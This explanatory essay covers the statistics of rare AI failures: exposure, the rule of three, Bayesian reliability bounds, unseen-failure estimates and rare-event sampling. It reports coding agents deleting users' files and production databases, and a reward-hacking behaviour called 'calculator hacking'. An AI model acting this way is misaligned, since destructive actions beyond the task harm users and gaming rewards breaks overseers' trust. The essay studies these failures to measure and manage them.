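# Rare failures of AI systems: what limited operating data can show, and how the gaps affect user trust

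## Rare failures, exposure and trust

A rare failure of an AI system is a harmful or unwanted outcome that happens too infrequently to appear reliably in the available tests or records. Developers can easily count the small mistakes that AI systems make often. For example, an afternoon of testing will reveal that a model gets one sum in fifty wrong. With a rare failure, people can know that it happens without knowing whether it happens once in a thousand uses or once in ten million. This uncertainty is due partly to statistics and partly to who holds the data. Users therefore have to decide how far to trust a system without knowing how often it fails in these ways, which would seem to be the most relevant number.

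File deletion by coding agents is a good example. A coding agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer as well as write text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the safety report for a new model family whose flagship is Sol, disclosed that the models went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, "though absolute rates remain low". Within about a week, users were reporting such behavior. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* collected several complaints, including one from a developer who said Sol had damaged a live production database and one from the investor Matt Shumer, who lost almost all the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Shumer's agent misread the shorthand for a user's home folder during a cleanup task and ran a command that erased the folder.

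OpenAI did not dispute that this happens. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding-agent team, said it had investigated "a handful of reports". He wrote that the deletions occurred "most commonly" when users gave the agent full access to the machine without a sandbox (a walled-off area that limits what a program can touch). Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* made the stronger claim that this was "almost always" the case. Neither phrase is a rate, and the statement does not include the number of sessions.

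The failure was not new. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the company Replit had wiped a live database during a code freeze, deleting data on more than 1,200 executives. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that in April 2026 an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software firm, in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a similar allegation against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Agents sometimes delete things they should leave alone, but nobody outside the developers can work out from these stories how often.

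### Failures divided by exposure

Exposure, the missing quantity, is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. People count it in whatever unit suits the system, such as conversations, miles, hours or tasks. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure.

A count of failures can be badly misleading without the number of sessions. Suppose one coding agent runs 80 million sessions in a month and its users report 40 file deletions, while a rival runs 400,000 sessions and its users report 4. The first agent has ten times as many reports, but it deleted files once in 2 million sessions and the rival once in 100,000, so the first is twenty times safer per session.

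Road-safety officials have dealt with this problem for years. The US regulator, NHTSA, publishes crash counts for automated vehicles with a warning that companies do not have to report their fleet size or mileage, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars driving many more miles. When it released its first crash data, NHTSA noted that manufacturers hold this information. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has asked the regulator to make companies report mileage in a standard form.

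For coding agents, too, developers hold the exposure data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's own agents and programming interface, which no outsider could have assembled. The company did the study because, as it wrote at the start, "we know surprisingly little about how people actually use agents in the real world".

The denominator of a failure rate should include only sessions in which the failure could occur. A chatbot conversation with no access to files, for example, cannot delete a home folder. Suppose that one session in a hundred runs with full access and no sandbox, and that every deletion happens in those sessions. A rate of one deletion per million sessions overall is then one per ten thousand in those sessions and zero in the rest. A developer who quotes only the overall rate could mislead the users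 most at risk, even though the figure is accurate. The number of deletions may also be undercounted, because people who restore a lost folder from a backup may never report the loss.

### Known rates, known unknowns and unlisted failures

Some uncommon failures have estimated rates. OpenAI forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with Sol would violate its harassment policy. To make this forecast, the company had Sol write a new final reply to past conversations and counted violations with an automated grader, a model that labels whether each output shows the unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the labels may be imprecise for behaviours this uncommon. The same exercise put disallowed sexual content at 0.07% of turns for Sol, compared with 0.05% for GPT-5.5. Despite the possible imprecision, readers can use these figures to judge whether the increase is acceptable and, later,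 to check whether the forecast came true.

File deletion is a known unknown, meaning that people know it can happen but not how often. In a test reported in the system card, OpenAI planted users' changes and data where an agent might overwrite them, and scored how well each model avoided doing so. Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. The test was adversarial by design, and if Sol failed as often in ordinary work, there would have been far more than a handful of complaints. The scores show which model handles hard cases better, but converting them into a failure rate would require knowing how often real users create such cases.

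Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary, made the phrase "known unknown" famous, and writers on AI use it in more than one sense. In vyraun's *The Rumsfeld Matrix for AI Reliability and Alignment Challenges*, it means a known failure mode "at unknown places", somewhere in the long tail of possible inputs. This is closely related to the sense of a known failure with an unknown rate, because an engineer who knew exactly which inputs caused a failure could find its rate by counting how often those inputs occur.

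An unknown unknown is a kind of failure nobody has thought of, so nobody is testing for it. One example is "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* as a new form of reward hacking. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a good score in training without doing what the developers wanted. The researchers show that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before release. Once the behaviour had a name, they could write a grader for it, and they later measured it at 35.2 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.4. A new failure can therefore be measured fairly quickly if someone notices it and has the logs.

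Developers can even assess the risk of kinds of failure that no one has seen yet. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) apply an idea from ecology to this problem in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. A naturalist who has recorded many animals can estimate the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet on the list. Similarly, the researchers put an upper limit on the probability that the next test output contains a failure unlike any seen so far, and the developer can stop testing once that limit is low enough. The limit covers all unseen kinds of failure combined and does not identify them.

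Much depends on what counts as "unlike". Under one definition from Li and colleagues, a failure is new if the existing safeguards would not have dealt with it. A safeguard that blocks commands to a production database does not protect a home folder, so Shumer's loss could count as a new failure, even though agents deleting data had been in the news for a year. Li and colleagues also list database deletion among the known failures that a developer can often fix or plan for. That is reasonable from a developer's perspective but less comforting for users, who kept running into versions of the same failure.

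### What one in a million means

A failure that occurs once in a million conversations would occur about 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year, in a service that handles 100 million conversations a day. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it at least once. For a rate *p* and *n* independent conversations, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives the middle column below.

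| True failure rate | Chance that a test of 10,000 conversations contains any | Failures per day at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 10 |

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that test conversations resemble real ones and that someone recognises the failure when it appears.

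Even very large samples can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million real conversations from four model releases, far more than most outside researchers can obtain, yet a one-in-a-million failure would appear only once or twice in that data. For behaviours that nobody had listed in advance, they set the lowest detectable rate at about 0.003%. At 100 million conversations a day, a new misbehaviour just below that rate could still occur nearly 3,000 times daily.

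A single user who has ten conversations a day would wait about 270 years, on average, to see a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. Personal experience therefore provides almost no evidence about failures this rare, and users have to rely on the developer's word and other people's stories.

### Trust, reliance and the two ways to be wrong

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will perform well in a situation where they could be harmed. This definition follows Lee and See's review, *Trust in automation*, which describes trust as an attitude and distinguishes it from behaviour. The relevant behaviour is reliance, which is what a person does with the system, such as accepting its advice or leaving it to work unsupervised. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. For example, an operator who trusts an autopilot may not have time to switch it on, and an employee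 may have to use a tool despite having doubts about it.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. As an example of overtrust, they cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in after its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

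Whether a person supervises an AI system too much or too little depends on how often it fails. Suppose that watching a coding agent takes one minute per session and always prevents a deletion, and that recovering from a deletion takes two working days, or 960 minutes. Watching then saves time overall if the agent would otherwise delete files more often than once in 960 sessions. Leaving the agent alone would be reckless if the rate were one in 200, but watching it would be mostly a waste of time if the rate were one in 100,000. A handful of reported deletions, without a count of the sessions they came from, is compatible with either rate. Good backups would shrink the loss, so supervision would be worthwhile only at a higher failure rate.

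This makes it hard to show that the public distrusts AI too much. Distrust, in Lee and See's sense, is trust that falls short of a system's real reliability, so when that reliability is unknown, nobody can tell whether a user's low trust is distrust or is justified. Experimenters avoid this problem by setting the system's error rate themselves.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on people who receive advice from AI and argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on that advice appropriately. They define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Even these measures are less informative when failures are rare, because someone who accepts all advice from a system that errs once in a million times will seem to judge it well until the error occurs.

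### From thin records to distrust

A common-sense explanation of why people distrust AI links several claims that sound plausible but differ in kind and need different evidence. It holds that the record contains too few failures to narrow the range of possible failure rates. In this account, users therefore cannot check an assurance such as "absolute rates remain low", and they distrust the system as a result.

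If the exposure is known, it follows mathematically that a small number of failures is consistent with a wide range of failure rates. Statistical theory gives the highest rate consistent with a given record. Experiments with better sampling methods or replayed conversations test how far developers can narrow the range before release.

Whether users can check an assurance depends on disclosure as much as on statistics. A developer with full logs might know its deletion rate to within a few percent but not publish it. Users would then be just as uninformed, but not because failures are scarce. Crash records, chatbot logs and incident databases are useful to compare because they differ so much in whether anyone publishes the exposure.

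The final step, that people distrust an assurance they cannot verify, is a psychological claim and the easiest to doubt. People who never encounter a failure may conclude that the system does not fail, and rely on it more. Shumer acknowledged that he had been running Sol in full-access mode. Experiments can test this step directly by varying how often a system fails and what participants hear about its failures. Surveys and insurance contracts provide less direct evidence. A respondent may distrust AI because of jobs or politics and have no view on failure rates, and an insurer may turn down a risk it cannot price without having an opinion on whether the system is safe.

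## What a record without failures can prove

Suppose a developer checks one million conversations with a chatbot and finds no case of some harmful behaviour. The chatbot may never behave that way, or it may do so only rarely. If it did so in one of every million conversations on average, the developer would still have had a 37% chance of finding no cases. At one in ten million, finding none would have been the likely result. A clean record can only rule out rates high enough that a failure would almost certainly have turned up.

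### The rule of three

The chance that *n* independent conversations contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. To get an upper bound at 95% confidence, one looks for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

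One million conversations without a failure therefore give an upper bound of 3 failures per million conversations. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would still have 300 failures daily.

| Clean conversations | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Failures per day still possible at 100 million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
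| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 3 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

A service of that size handles 300 million conversations in three days, so once a popular chatbot is in use, the number of conversations is rarely the obstacle. The difficulty is checking them all for failures. Developers don't have that traffic before release.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have produced at least one failure in at least 95% of such tests. It is not the probability that this system's rate lies below the bound, which depends on what else people know about the system. The bound is also not an estimate of the rate, since a chatbot that never fails and one that fails on average three times per million conversations can both complete a million conversations without a failure.

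At 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3. At 95% confidence, it rises to 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two, so a single failure in a million conversations raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3 to 4.7 per million.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Someone who depends on a system may care less about a bound than about how much longer the system will run without failing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) addressed this question in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, which updates an observer's prior beliefs with evidence.

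Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate *λ* per hour, so that its chance of running for *t* hours without failure is exp(−*λt*). An observer with no opinion about *λ* might treat every value as equally plausible, which is called a flat prior. After *t* clean hours, Bayes' theorem weights each value by how well it predicted the clean run, and the observer's beliefs about *λ* have the density *t* exp(−*λt*). The chance of a further *s* hours without failure is the average of exp(−*λs*) over that density:

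∫ exp(−*λs*) · *t* exp(−*λt*) d*λ* = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should expect an even chance of another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of another 10,000. The same density gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/*t*, so someone who accepts the flat prior can read the rule of three as a statement of probability.

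Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is rather unrealistic. They chose it because a more common way of representing ignorance breaks down when the record contains no failures. They also tried more optimistic priors, which did not help much. In one example, the system is required to have a median time to failure of a million hours, meaning a 50% chance of surviving that long, and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing. This test could raise an observer's estimate of that chance to 50% only if the estimate was already 46% beforehand.

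For life-critical software in civil aircraft, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement isn't excessive. But an observer without strong prior beliefs would need to see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to expect a 50% chance of another billion failure-free hours.

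Testers can save time by running many copies of a system at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, calculated how much this would help for a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would average about ten billion hours between failures, so even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. Testers can also feed in inputs faster than they arrive in service, but this helps only some systems. If software receives one input a day in service and a tester can try one in a tenth of a second, the expected wait with a single copy is 1.3 years. A flight-control system handles ten or more inputs every second, which leaves little room for speeding up.

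Chatbots are easier to test for rare failures because developers can run thousands of copies in parallel and, for most unwanted replies, need a bound on the failure rate closer to one in a million than one in a billion. Butler and Finelli's pessimism about testing applies in full only where an AI system controls something as dangerous as an aircraft.

Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs whose failure rates fell as testers removed bugs, and extrapolated the trend to the aviation requirement. Finding just the last bug that testers would need to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fix tends to remove a rarer fault and improve reliability by less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults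 each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each of these faults matters little by itself, but a large program may contain a great many of them.

### Why a comparison needs more miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so the equivalent distance for injuries is 3.9 million miles.

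Even a car that is moderately safer than a human driver would probably fail the test for deaths, which requires driving 275 million miles without causing one. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average over that distance, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. A car that is 20% safer would pass 9% of the time, and one that is ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time. A company whose cars are only moderately safer therefore cannot rely on a clean record, and has to compare their death rate with that of human drivers, which takes much longer.

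Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3.0 deaths on average and the 20% safer car about 2.4. Counts of rare events vary randomly by roughly the square root of the count, here about 1.5, so a gap of 0.6 would be invisible. As the miles accumulate, the gap grows in proportion to them, while the random variation grows only with their square root. By 11.3 billion miles the averages are about 124 and 99 deaths. The gap of 25 is then two and a half times the random variation of 10, which is enough for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock obtain the distance from this formula, in which *h* is the human death rate and *c* is the car's:

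*n* = *c* × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(*h* − *c*)]²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real improvement at 80%. Dropping the 0.842 reduces the requirement to about 5 billion miles, but then the chance of detecting that a car is 20% safer is only 50%. Because the gap between the rates is squared, small improvements take many more miles to demonstrate. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

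Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". When they wrote, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. Driverless fleets have since driven many times that distance, but the number of miles needed for a comparison has not changed. Chatbot developers face the same problem. To show that a failure rate is at most one in a million, a developer needs 3 million conversations without a failure. Showing that a new model fails 20% less often than an old one whose rate is known to be exactly one in a million takes about 124 million conversations, by the same formula.

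### Letting engineering evidence count

Before a car maker begins road tests, its engineers have run simulations and may have verified parts of the design, such as a separate system that brings the car to a safe stop. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, lets engineers count this evidence without claiming more knowledge than they have. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) used it in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* to reanalyse the RAND problem. Strigini had argued in 1993 that testing alone could not establish very high reliability.

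An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible range of failure rates. Few engineers could justify one. Zhao and colleagues ask for something simpler, namely the probability *θ* that the car's death rate is at or below some engineering goal *ε*. Many complete priors fit that statement, and their theorem finds the one that gives the least confidence in the car. If the car has driven *n* miles without a death, and *ε* is lower than the bound *p* that the company wants to establish, then the company can claim that the death rate is within *p* with at least this confidence:

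*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Under the worst prior, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses the goal has a death rate right at *p*. Of the unacceptable cars, one with that rate is the most likely to complete *n* miles without a death, so it is the hardest to detect.

In the numerical example, *p* is the human death rate and *ε* is a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets the goal *ε* needs 69 million death-free miles to reach 95% confidence, a quarter of the RAND figure, because the driving only has to roughly double the odds, from nine to one (90%) to nineteen to one (95%). An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million miles.

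| Prior probability that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is no worse than they are |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues give the 10% and 90% figures, and the other two follow from their formula. At 50%, the distance is almost the same as in the RAND calculation. At 95%, the assessor needs no road testing because the prior belief is already enough to reach the conclusion.

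The method is more lenient in some respects and stricter in others. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim better than the engineering goal, because the assessor never claimed to know anything about rates below it. The method can also require more driving after a death. After one death, supporting a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles with a 90% prior, compared with 1.15 billion with a flat prior.

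The theorem guarantees that the conclusion follows from the prior, but it cannot show that 90% was the right number. Two assessors who disagree about the engineering can need distances that differ by a factor of seven. Zhao and colleagues accept that nobody has settled how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels that people want from cars. They hope to rely on safety systems that do not use machine learning and are simple enough to verify by conventional methods. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent is probably a sandbox. Engineers can inspect and test the code that keeps an agent out of a user's home folder, and could reasonably have a strong prior belief that it works. It is much harder to see what would justify a 90% belief that the model would stay out of the folder without the sandbox.

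### One cause, many failures

All these calculations treat each mile or conversation as an independent chance to fail, but real failures often come in clusters. Software may receive a run of similar inputs that it handles badly, or a first error may corrupt its internal state and make further errors more likely. An AI agent in a long session has a similar weakness because its earlier mistakes stay in the text it works from.

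Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, measure the clustering by the probability, here called *q*, that one failure is immediately followed by another. The chance of a clean record of *n* tests then becomes

(1 − *p*) × [1 − (1 − *q*)*p*/(1 − *p*)]ⁿ⁻¹

If tests are independent, a failure is no more likely after another failure than at any other time, so *q* equals *p* and the expression reduces to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the other extreme, *q* is 1 and the chance of a clean record is 1 − *p* no matter how many tests are run, so a million clean results provide no more evidence than one.

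For rare failures, the formula makes *n* clustered tests equivalent to roughly *n*(1 − *q*) independent ones, where *q* is the probability that the test after a failure also fails. If *q* is 0.9, a million clean tests count as 100,000 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in a million to 30 in a million.

Chatbots are especially prone to failures with a shared cause because millions of people use copies of the same model. Suppose a record of a million clean conversations covers 30 days, and the failure happens only when something outside the model goes wrong, such as a faulty update to a tool that every copy uses. The failure would affect users everywhere on a bad day and nobody on other days, so the million conversations amount to only 30 trials. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of nearly 10% on *p*, the chance that a given day is bad, so the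 record cannot rule out an average of almost three bad days a month.

More testing without failures does not always justify more confidence. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao find that if an assessor has any suspicion that test results are correlated, the confidence they can safely claim rises at first as tests pass without failures, but eventually falls. A very long run without failures could also mean that the tests were too easy or that nobody was noticing the failures.

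If the software might contain no faults at all, the confidence levels off instead of falling. With a 70% belief that the software is faultless and a 10% suspicion of clustering, Salako and Zhao's formula puts the ceiling at about 88%. They do not expect driving software built on machine learning to be faultless, and large language models are hardly more likely to be.

### Updates and new uses

A clean record is evidence only about the system that produced it. Suppose a developer replaces a model after a million clean conversations, and the new version has completed 10,000 without a failure. Strictly applied, the rule of three gives the new version an upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would allow 30,000 daily failures, compared with 300 under the old bound. The new model may well be better, but the old record does not prove it. Littlewood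 and Strigini point out that even an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be.

Throwing away the old record wastes evidence if there is good reason to think the update did no harm. Zhao and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which takes as input the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to establish human-level safety with the 90% prior. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can transfer the whole record and needs no more driving. At 99% confidence, the new version must itself drive about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80%, about 170 million.

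This last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch, because the 90% belief about the engineering goal applied only to the old version. The assessor assumes only an 80% chance that the new version is no worse than the old one, which is a weaker starting point. An assessor who could defend the 90% belief for the new version directly would do better to assess it from scratch.

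In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the older GPT-5.5 at protecting users' work, so high confidence that an update to a language model did no harm would need its own evidence.

A record without failures can lose most of its value as evidence when the conditions of use change, even if the system stays the same and the new conditions look easier. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. Bad conditions make up 14% of driving situations in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, which the researchers take to justify 90% confidence that the change does no harm. Under their cautious assumptions, 1,000 failure-free situations from the colder months count for only as much as about 120 from the warmer ones.

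Coding agents may well move in the opposite direction, as users who have had no trouble give them more access. If only one session in a hundred has full access, a million sessions without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate for full-access use. If half of all users later switch to full access, the overall bound of 3 in a million no longer applies to how people use the agent.

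### Failures that nobody notices

The rule of three also assumes that someone recognises every failure. If reviewers or automated graders catch only half, the 3/*n* bound covers only the failures they would catch, and the bound on all failures doubles to 6/*n*. If they catch a tenth, it becomes 30/*n*, or 30 in a million for a million conversations. Graders do make mistakes, and estimating how many rare failures they miss requires examples of those failures, which are scarce.

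Logs can also record that something failed without recording how. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car's planned move. It can fail by stepping in needlessly or by not stepping in when it should. In their illustration, 50,000 decisions include two failures of each kind. A less detailed log would show only that there were four failures, so the assessor wouldn't know how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad find that even a cautious reading of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

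Some labels are uncertain even in a detailed log. When the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, nobody can observe what would have happened without the braking. Analysts have to simulate it, and the result depends on how they model other road users' behavior. Salako and Muhammad assume that the labels are correct, so this uncertainty adds to the problem they measure.

### Estimating what remains unseen

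The rule of three covers a failure that has not appeared. Once testing has turned up several kinds of failure, the developer also wants to know how many future failures will be of kinds not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate addresses this question and is the classic version of the ecological reasoning that Li and colleagues apply to pre-deployment testing.

A developer can estimate the chance of seeing a new kind of failure from the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a test of 100,000 conversations contains 60 failures of 15 kinds, and six of those kinds appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is 6 in 100,000. Dividing 6 by the 60 failures gives the estimated share of future failures that will be of a new kind, about 10%. If every kind had appeared several times, the developer would have reason to think that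 the kinds already found covered most of the failures users will meet.

To see why this works, suppose one kind of failure occurs at rate *p*. The chance that it appears exactly once in *n* conversations is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that it doesn't appear in *n* conversations but does in the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Dividing the first expression by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost identical to the second when *p* is small. The same holds when we add up over all kinds of failure, so the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by *n*, estimates the total probability of the kinds not yet seen. We can calculate this estimate without knowing how many kinds there are or how often each occurs.

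On a record with no failures, the estimate is zero, which is clearly too low, so the developer has to go back to the rule of three. The estimate is also unreliable when only a few kinds of failure have been seen exactly once, since a count of six could easily have been three or nine. And it covers only how often new kinds will appear, not how serious they will be, which could range from a rude reply to a deleted database.

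Like the limit that Li and colleagues calculate, the estimate depends on how people sort failures into kinds. An erased home folder and an erased database add two to the number of kinds seen once if the developer lists them separately, but add nothing if the developer counts both as data deletion, because that kind has then been seen more than once.

Clustering makes the estimate too low. If a faulty tool update causes the same new failure in 50 conversations on one day, that kind of failure is not counted because it has appeared 50 times, even though it had a single cause. The estimate also assumes that future conversations resemble the tested ones, so an update or a new group of users makes it unreliable, as it does the rule of three.

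Poor detection is probably the most serious difficulty for AI systems. A kind of failure enters the count only if someone recognises it as a failure. Until OpenAI's researchers noticed calculator hacking, it would have contributed nothing to a Good-Turing estimate, however often it occurred.

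## Sampling methods for counting rare outputs

A developer who knows which failure to look for can estimate its rate by running the model many times and counting failures, but rare failures require very many runs. If the failure rate is *p* and the developer makes *n* independent runs, the expected number of failures is *np*. The observed count typically differs from this by about √(*np*), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(*np*). Reducing that error to 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs if the failure rate is one in a million.

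Setting an upper bound of one in a million on a failure rate takes far fewer runs than estimating a rate that low. By the rule of three, 3 million runs without a failure are enough. But a developer who wants to know whether an update made a failure twice as common needs estimates of the failure rate before and after the update, not just an upper bound.

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting are two standard ways to estimate a small probability with far fewer runs than direct sampling would need. Engineers and financial analysts have used such methods for decades, and since 2024 researchers have been adapting them to count rare outputs from language models.

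### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each output to undo the change. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the original model produces output *x*, let *q*(*x*) be the probability that an altered model produces it, and let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if not. Then

P(failure) = Σ *p*(*x*) *F*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *F*(*x*)

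The second sum is an average over the altered model's outputs, so researchers can estimate it by sampling *n* outputs from that model, adding up the weights *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of the failures, and dividing by *n*. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it generates text, so anyone with full access to both models can calculate the weights exactly.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some question once in a million times. An altered version does so 10% of the time, and every harmful answer is exactly 100,000 times as likely as before. Of 1,000 answers from the altered version, about 100 are harmful. Each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, for a total of 0.001, and dividing by the 1,000 answers gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million for the original model. The relative error is about 9.5%, slightly lower than plain sampling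 would give with 100 million answers from the original model.

### How a precise-looking estimate can be wrong

The weights make the estimate correct on average, provided the altered model can produce every output that counts as a failure, but any single estimate may still be far off. A failure can often happen in several ways, and the altered model may make only some of them common.

Suppose a coding agent deletes the user's files once in a million runs of a task. One deletion in ten happens because the agent misreads a folder's name, and the other nine happen because it writes a wrong path into a script. Researchers alter the agent so that it misreads the name in 10% of runs but makes the script mistake no more often than before. In 1,000 runs, they would see about 100 deletions, all from misread names. After correcting for the alteration, they would estimate a rate of one in 10 million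 with an apparent error of about 10%, although the true rate is ten times higher.

About one in every 1,100 sets of 1,000 runs would contain a script mistake. That mistake is equally likely in both agents, so it has a weight of 1 and would raise the set's estimate to about one in a thousand. The average over all possible sets is correct, but nearly every set gives an answer that is ten times too low, and the rest give one that is a thousand times too high.

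Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. Their result gives the squared relative error as

(1 − *r* + *D*)/(*nr*)

Here *r* is the share of the altered model's outputs that are failures, and *D* measures how unevenly the alteration amplified the different ways of failing. In the harmful-answer example, *D* is zero. In the file-deletion example, it is about 90,000, and the real standard error is about 30 times the true rate. Researchers have to estimate *D* from a sample that is missing the runs that would make *D* large.

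Mean squared relative error, a common way of scoring estimates, can hide the same mistake. It gives an estimate of zero a penalty of 1, and an estimate 100 times the true value a penalty of 9,801. Yang and colleagues show one event, with a probability of about one in 10 billion, for which the estimates were widely scattered and mostly far too low. By this score, importance sampling improved on plain sampling more for that event than for any other. They instead report the factor within which 95% of repeated estimates fall.

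### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It needs a score that rises as an output gets closer to failure. If the failure is a reply that runs on for 20,000 tokens, for example, the score can be the length of the reply. Researchers choose rising levels *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on, with the failure itself as the last level *L*ₖ. Then

P(failure) = P(*L*₁) × P(*L*₂ given *L*₁) × … × P(*L*ₖ given *L*ₖ₋₁)

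Splitting methods score ordinary samples by how close they come to failure and set a threshold that a tenth of them pass. They copy the samples that passed, alter the copies slightly, reject any alteration that falls below the threshold, and then set a higher threshold that a tenth of the new samples pass. A one-in-a-million failure takes six of these steps, because 0.1⁶ is one in a million.

An estimate of a one-in-ten probability from *n* samples has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1*n*), or 9/*n*. If the steps are independent, the squared errors add up to 54/*n* over six steps. A 10% error overall means 54/*n* = 0.01, so each step needs 5,400 samples and the whole calculation needs about 32,000. If the output is ten times rarer, plain sampling needs ten times as many samples, while splitting needs only one more step and slightly more samples in each existing step.

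| Failure rate | Runs for a 10% error by plain sampling | Runs for a 10% error in independent steps of one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 8,100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 32,400 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100 billion | 72,900 |

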